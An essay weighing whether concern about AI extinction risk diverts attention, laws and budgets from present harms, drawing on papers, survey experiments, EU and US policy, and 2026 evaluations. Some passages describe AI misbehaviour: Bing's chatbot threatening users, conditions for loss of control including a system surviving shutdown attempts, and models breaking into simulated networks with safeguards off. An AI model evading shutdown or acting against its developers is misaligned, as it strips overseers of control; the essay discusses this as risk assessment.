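*AI and the falling sky* (Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, 2024), published in a medical ethics journal, argues that existential risk diverts attention because it makes headlines, and that people repeat the story and give it more weight than the evidence supports. It also argues that technology executives have a conflict of interest when they lead the public debate on AI ethics, since their companies profit from AI. It says several harms are already happening: biased algorithms, false information that chatbots present as fact, the loss of creative work, misinformation and threats to privacy.

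Their best evidence about funding concerns longtermism, the view that improving the distant future is a key moral priority. They report that William MacAskill, one of its leading advocates, concedes that it favours moving resources from present problems, such as global poverty, to preventing existential risk. His concession is about what longtermism implies, and doesn't show that funders took money from work on biased algorithms.

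In 2023, the year of the two open letters, the journal Nature polled 1,600 scientists about AI in research, and 58% said it could entrench bias or discrimination. Jecker and colleagues cite the poll to show that present harms trouble people, but it also suggests, contrary to their argument about attention, that the extinction debate had not stopped scientists from thinking about those harms. The paper ends by asking readers to take existential risk seriously alongside other concerns.

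O'Sullivan made a harsher version of the argument in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay published in Noema magazine in December 2025. He argues that AI executives gain from talk of extinction because it makes them look indispensable and draws scrutiny away from what their products do now. His examples of neglected harm include algorithms that direct warehouse workers' every movement and the trauma content moderators suffer from the material they review.

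O'Sullivan cites three examples as evidence on lawmaking. The strongest is Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce, now part of the AI Security Institute, because it was set up to work mainly on extreme risks. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI placed its strongest duties on developers of very large models, but this example is out of date because President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The EU's AI Act has a section on risks from general-purpose models, but it also addresses present harms by banning social scoring and regulating hiring software.

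He also says that wealthy donors have paid for research on AI safety and that young researchers follow the money and prestige. This is plausible, but he gives no budget or staffing figures. Without them, a reader can't tell whether work on present harms shrank, grew more slowly than it otherwise would have, or was unaffected.

### Common causes

Brauner and Chan (2023) replied to the displacement claim in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, published in Time magazine in August. They had helped write the extinction statement and collect signatures for it, so they were defending their own project. They argue that present harms and extinction risk share causes that governments can work on.

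One cause is that developers don't know how to make AI systems reliably do what they intend. Brauner and Chan describe an American health system that wanted an algorithm to give care to the patients who needed it most. The algorithm used past spending as a stand-in for need, but hospitals had historically spent less on Black patients, so it underestimated their need. The system pursued the goal it was given, but that goal was slightly wrong. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this type of error goal misspecification and lists it among the ways a future system could come to act against its developers' intentions.

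The other cause is competition combined with weak accountability. Microsoft rushed out its Bing chatbot, which then threatened users. The Dutch tax authority automated its fraud checks to improve efficiency and wrongly accused tens of thousands of families, many of whom fell into poverty. Brauner and Chan expect the same pressures to lead companies to give more powerful systems more autonomy with less testing.

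They propose four remedies: public oversight of computing power and data, independent audits, human control of critical decisions, and a shift in spending from making AI smarter to making it safer and studying its effects on society. Audits are the most convincing, because a law that lets inspectors examine a company's models would help them find both a biased hiring system and a model that can evade shutdown.

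But problems with a common cause may still need different remedies. The hospital could choose a better measure of need, while nobody knows how to specify the goals of a much more capable system. Monitoring large amounts of computing power would probably have missed the Dutch fraud checks, which needed far fewer resources than a frontier model. And an expert in employment discrimination can't easily switch to testing whether a model could help someone build a pathogen. Brauner and Chan concede that the two kinds of work sometimes differ. Their reply is therefore more convincing about lawmakers' time, since one law can serve both purposes, than about staff.

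### What happens to public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the version of this claim about public attention in three online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

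The researchers assigned each participant to one of four groups. One group read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as an existential threat. Another read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times, to keep the writing style consistent across topics. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In later studies, participants also rated how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter.

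The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of immediate harms, which should have fallen if the displacement claim were right, rose by 0.18 points in the first study. In the third, which asked for all three types of rating, the changes were too small to distinguish from chance once the researchers allowed for the number of tests they ran. Participants in every group thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

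One result did provide weak evidence of displacement. In the second study, people who read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for multiple tests, this narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.051, against the usual threshold of 0.05). The third study found a rise of 0.11 points, which could easily be chance. Its published figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so a fall as large as the second study's is unlikely.

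This is good evidence against a large and immediate effect on public concern, but weaker evidence about the effect of years of news coverage, since participants read five headlines once. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue from a campaigner's perspective that messages about extinction have failed to mobilise the public for long, whereas concern rises when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 people to check this. If they are right, messages about extinction draw little public attention away from present harms.

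The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes too far in treating the result of the experiments as proof that the claim about distraction "simply is not true". A participant can rate both discrimination and extinction nine out of ten. But if a ministry with ten AI specialists assigns six of them to testing frontier models, it has only four left to check welfare software, however worried the public is about welfare. Hoes and Gilardi did measure support for AI policies in their second study, but their article doesn't report the result, and support for a policy doesn't guarantee a budget for it. Hoes was more careful than the blogger in a University of Zurich press release, where she said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

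### Laws and budgets since 2025

Political leaders spent some time on catastrophic risk in 2023. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 article, mentions discussions of existential risk at the White House and 10 Downing Street before the Bletchley summit. To show displacement, someone would have to find a measure on present harms that stalled because of these discussions.

Recent American policy suggests that AI laws stall mainly for a different reason, which is opposition to regulating AI at all. According to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, an opinion piece hostile to President Trump, he signed an order in January 2025 removing barriers to AI development. Congress then declined to pass a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, and in December 2025 he tried to block state regulation by executive order. A ban on state AI laws would stop rules on discrimination as well as on frontier models.

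Events in Europe fit the displacement claim more closely. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. That November, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules that address present harms from high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants. But the Commission cited late technical standards and the burden on business as its reasons, and did not say that it needed the time to work on frontier risks.

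A law on catastrophic risk could also displace other laws directly. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill on frontier AI that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would have overridden some state laws. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) doubted that it was better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would have overridden. If the final text overrode a state's rules on biased hiring software, people there would lose a protection against a present harm. Anthropic has said it will rewrite the wording, so this displacement is possible but has not yet happened.

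There are also few laws specifically about catastrophic risk. Bengio and colleagues found that 12 companies published or updated plans for managing frontier risks in 2025, but that most such efforts were voluntary and only a few jurisdictions had begun to require them. This is weak evidence against the claim, because lawmakers can spend a lot of time on a subject without passing anything.

There is even less evidence about funding. Britain gave its taskforce on extreme risks an initial £100 million in 2023, but it is unclear how the government would otherwise have used the money. A proper test would compare what the same governments and foundations spent on extreme risks and on present harms before and after 2023. Both subjects also compete for money with data centres, in which companies have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. Taking a small share of that for safety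 and social research, as Brauner and Chan suggest, would leave neither subject worse off.

### One assessment or two

The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of the Bletchley summit, so it is a good test of whether the summit's follow-up displaced other subjects. The first edition, in January 2025, covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage as well as loss of control. The 2026 edition dropped the first four to concentrate on risks "at the frontier of AI capabilities".

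Bengio and colleagues kept labour in the report. They cite an estimate that AI could affect the tasks in about 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones. They report that studies in the United States and Denmark found no link between AI and overall employment, while several others found falling employment among early-career workers in the most exposed occupations. This is more detail on jobs than Ramos has given in her interviews. The report has no section on market concentration, although the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw writes in a foreword that it reviews the concentration of power.

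The assessment used to cover bias and no longer does, which looks like displacement. The report explains the change as a division of labour with the UN's new scientific panel on AI, which is meant to consider the broader effects. According to the United Nations, the panel has 40 members from every region, and its preliminary report of July 2026 covers seven domains. The arrangement seems reasonable if governments read both reports, but if they read only the one on frontier risks, the assessment they use will no longer cover bias.

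Concentration of power is hard to classify as only a present harm or only a catastrophic risk. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, says that fears of malicious superintelligence have overshadowed AI's political and economic risks, which supports the claim that attention to catastrophic risk displaces other harms. But he also explores an extreme scenario, in which human-level AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. A government that limited concentration today would be addressing both one of the harms Ramos stresses most and a possible catastrophe.

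### Is the risk still speculative?

Jecker and colleagues wrote in 2024 that forecasts of existential risk from AI cannot draw on empirical evidence, unlike forecasts of other serious risks. This is still mostly true of extinction, but researchers now measure some of the capabilities that could cause a catastrophe.

The clearest recent example comes from the AI Security Institute, the British body that absorbed the Frontier AI Taskforce. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, the institute reported that two OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The institute had not planted a way in. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time, and no model had completed the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network until April.

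The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. The institute had switched off the safeguards on the public versions of the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Still, a criminal who stole such a model, or bypassed its safeguards, would have a capability that no public model is known to have had a year earlier. Criminals already use weaker models in cyberattacks, so this danger is partly a present harm.

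Extinction or a permanent loss of control would take much more than this. Bengio and colleagues set out three conditions for losing control of an AI system. It would need the capabilities, including working alone for long periods and surviving attempts to shut it down. It would need a tendency to use them against people's intentions, because someone told it to or because its training had gone wrong. It would also need to have the access and permissions to do serious damage where it operated. They judged that current systems lacked the capabilities, but their evidence stops before December 2025, and the cyber results show how much one of the relevant skills has improved since then.

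Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment in its newer models, meaning that they might act against their developers' intentions, as very low in 2025 and low in August 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), outside reviewers at the evaluation organisation METR, agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and based only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication.

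METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came just over two weeks later and drew on much more private data. It concerns the danger that AI systems will speed up AI research faster than people can manage the results. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

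These reviews give little support to the idea that today's models are about to end humanity. They don't support waiting either, since a risk that is low mainly because models lack the capability will probably rise as they gain it. It is still fair to call extinction speculative, because it depends on several further steps that nobody has observed, but the word doesn't suit large-scale cyberattacks. A health ministry that strengthens its hospitals' networks against models like these is responding to a test result, and it doesn't need a view on extinction to do so.
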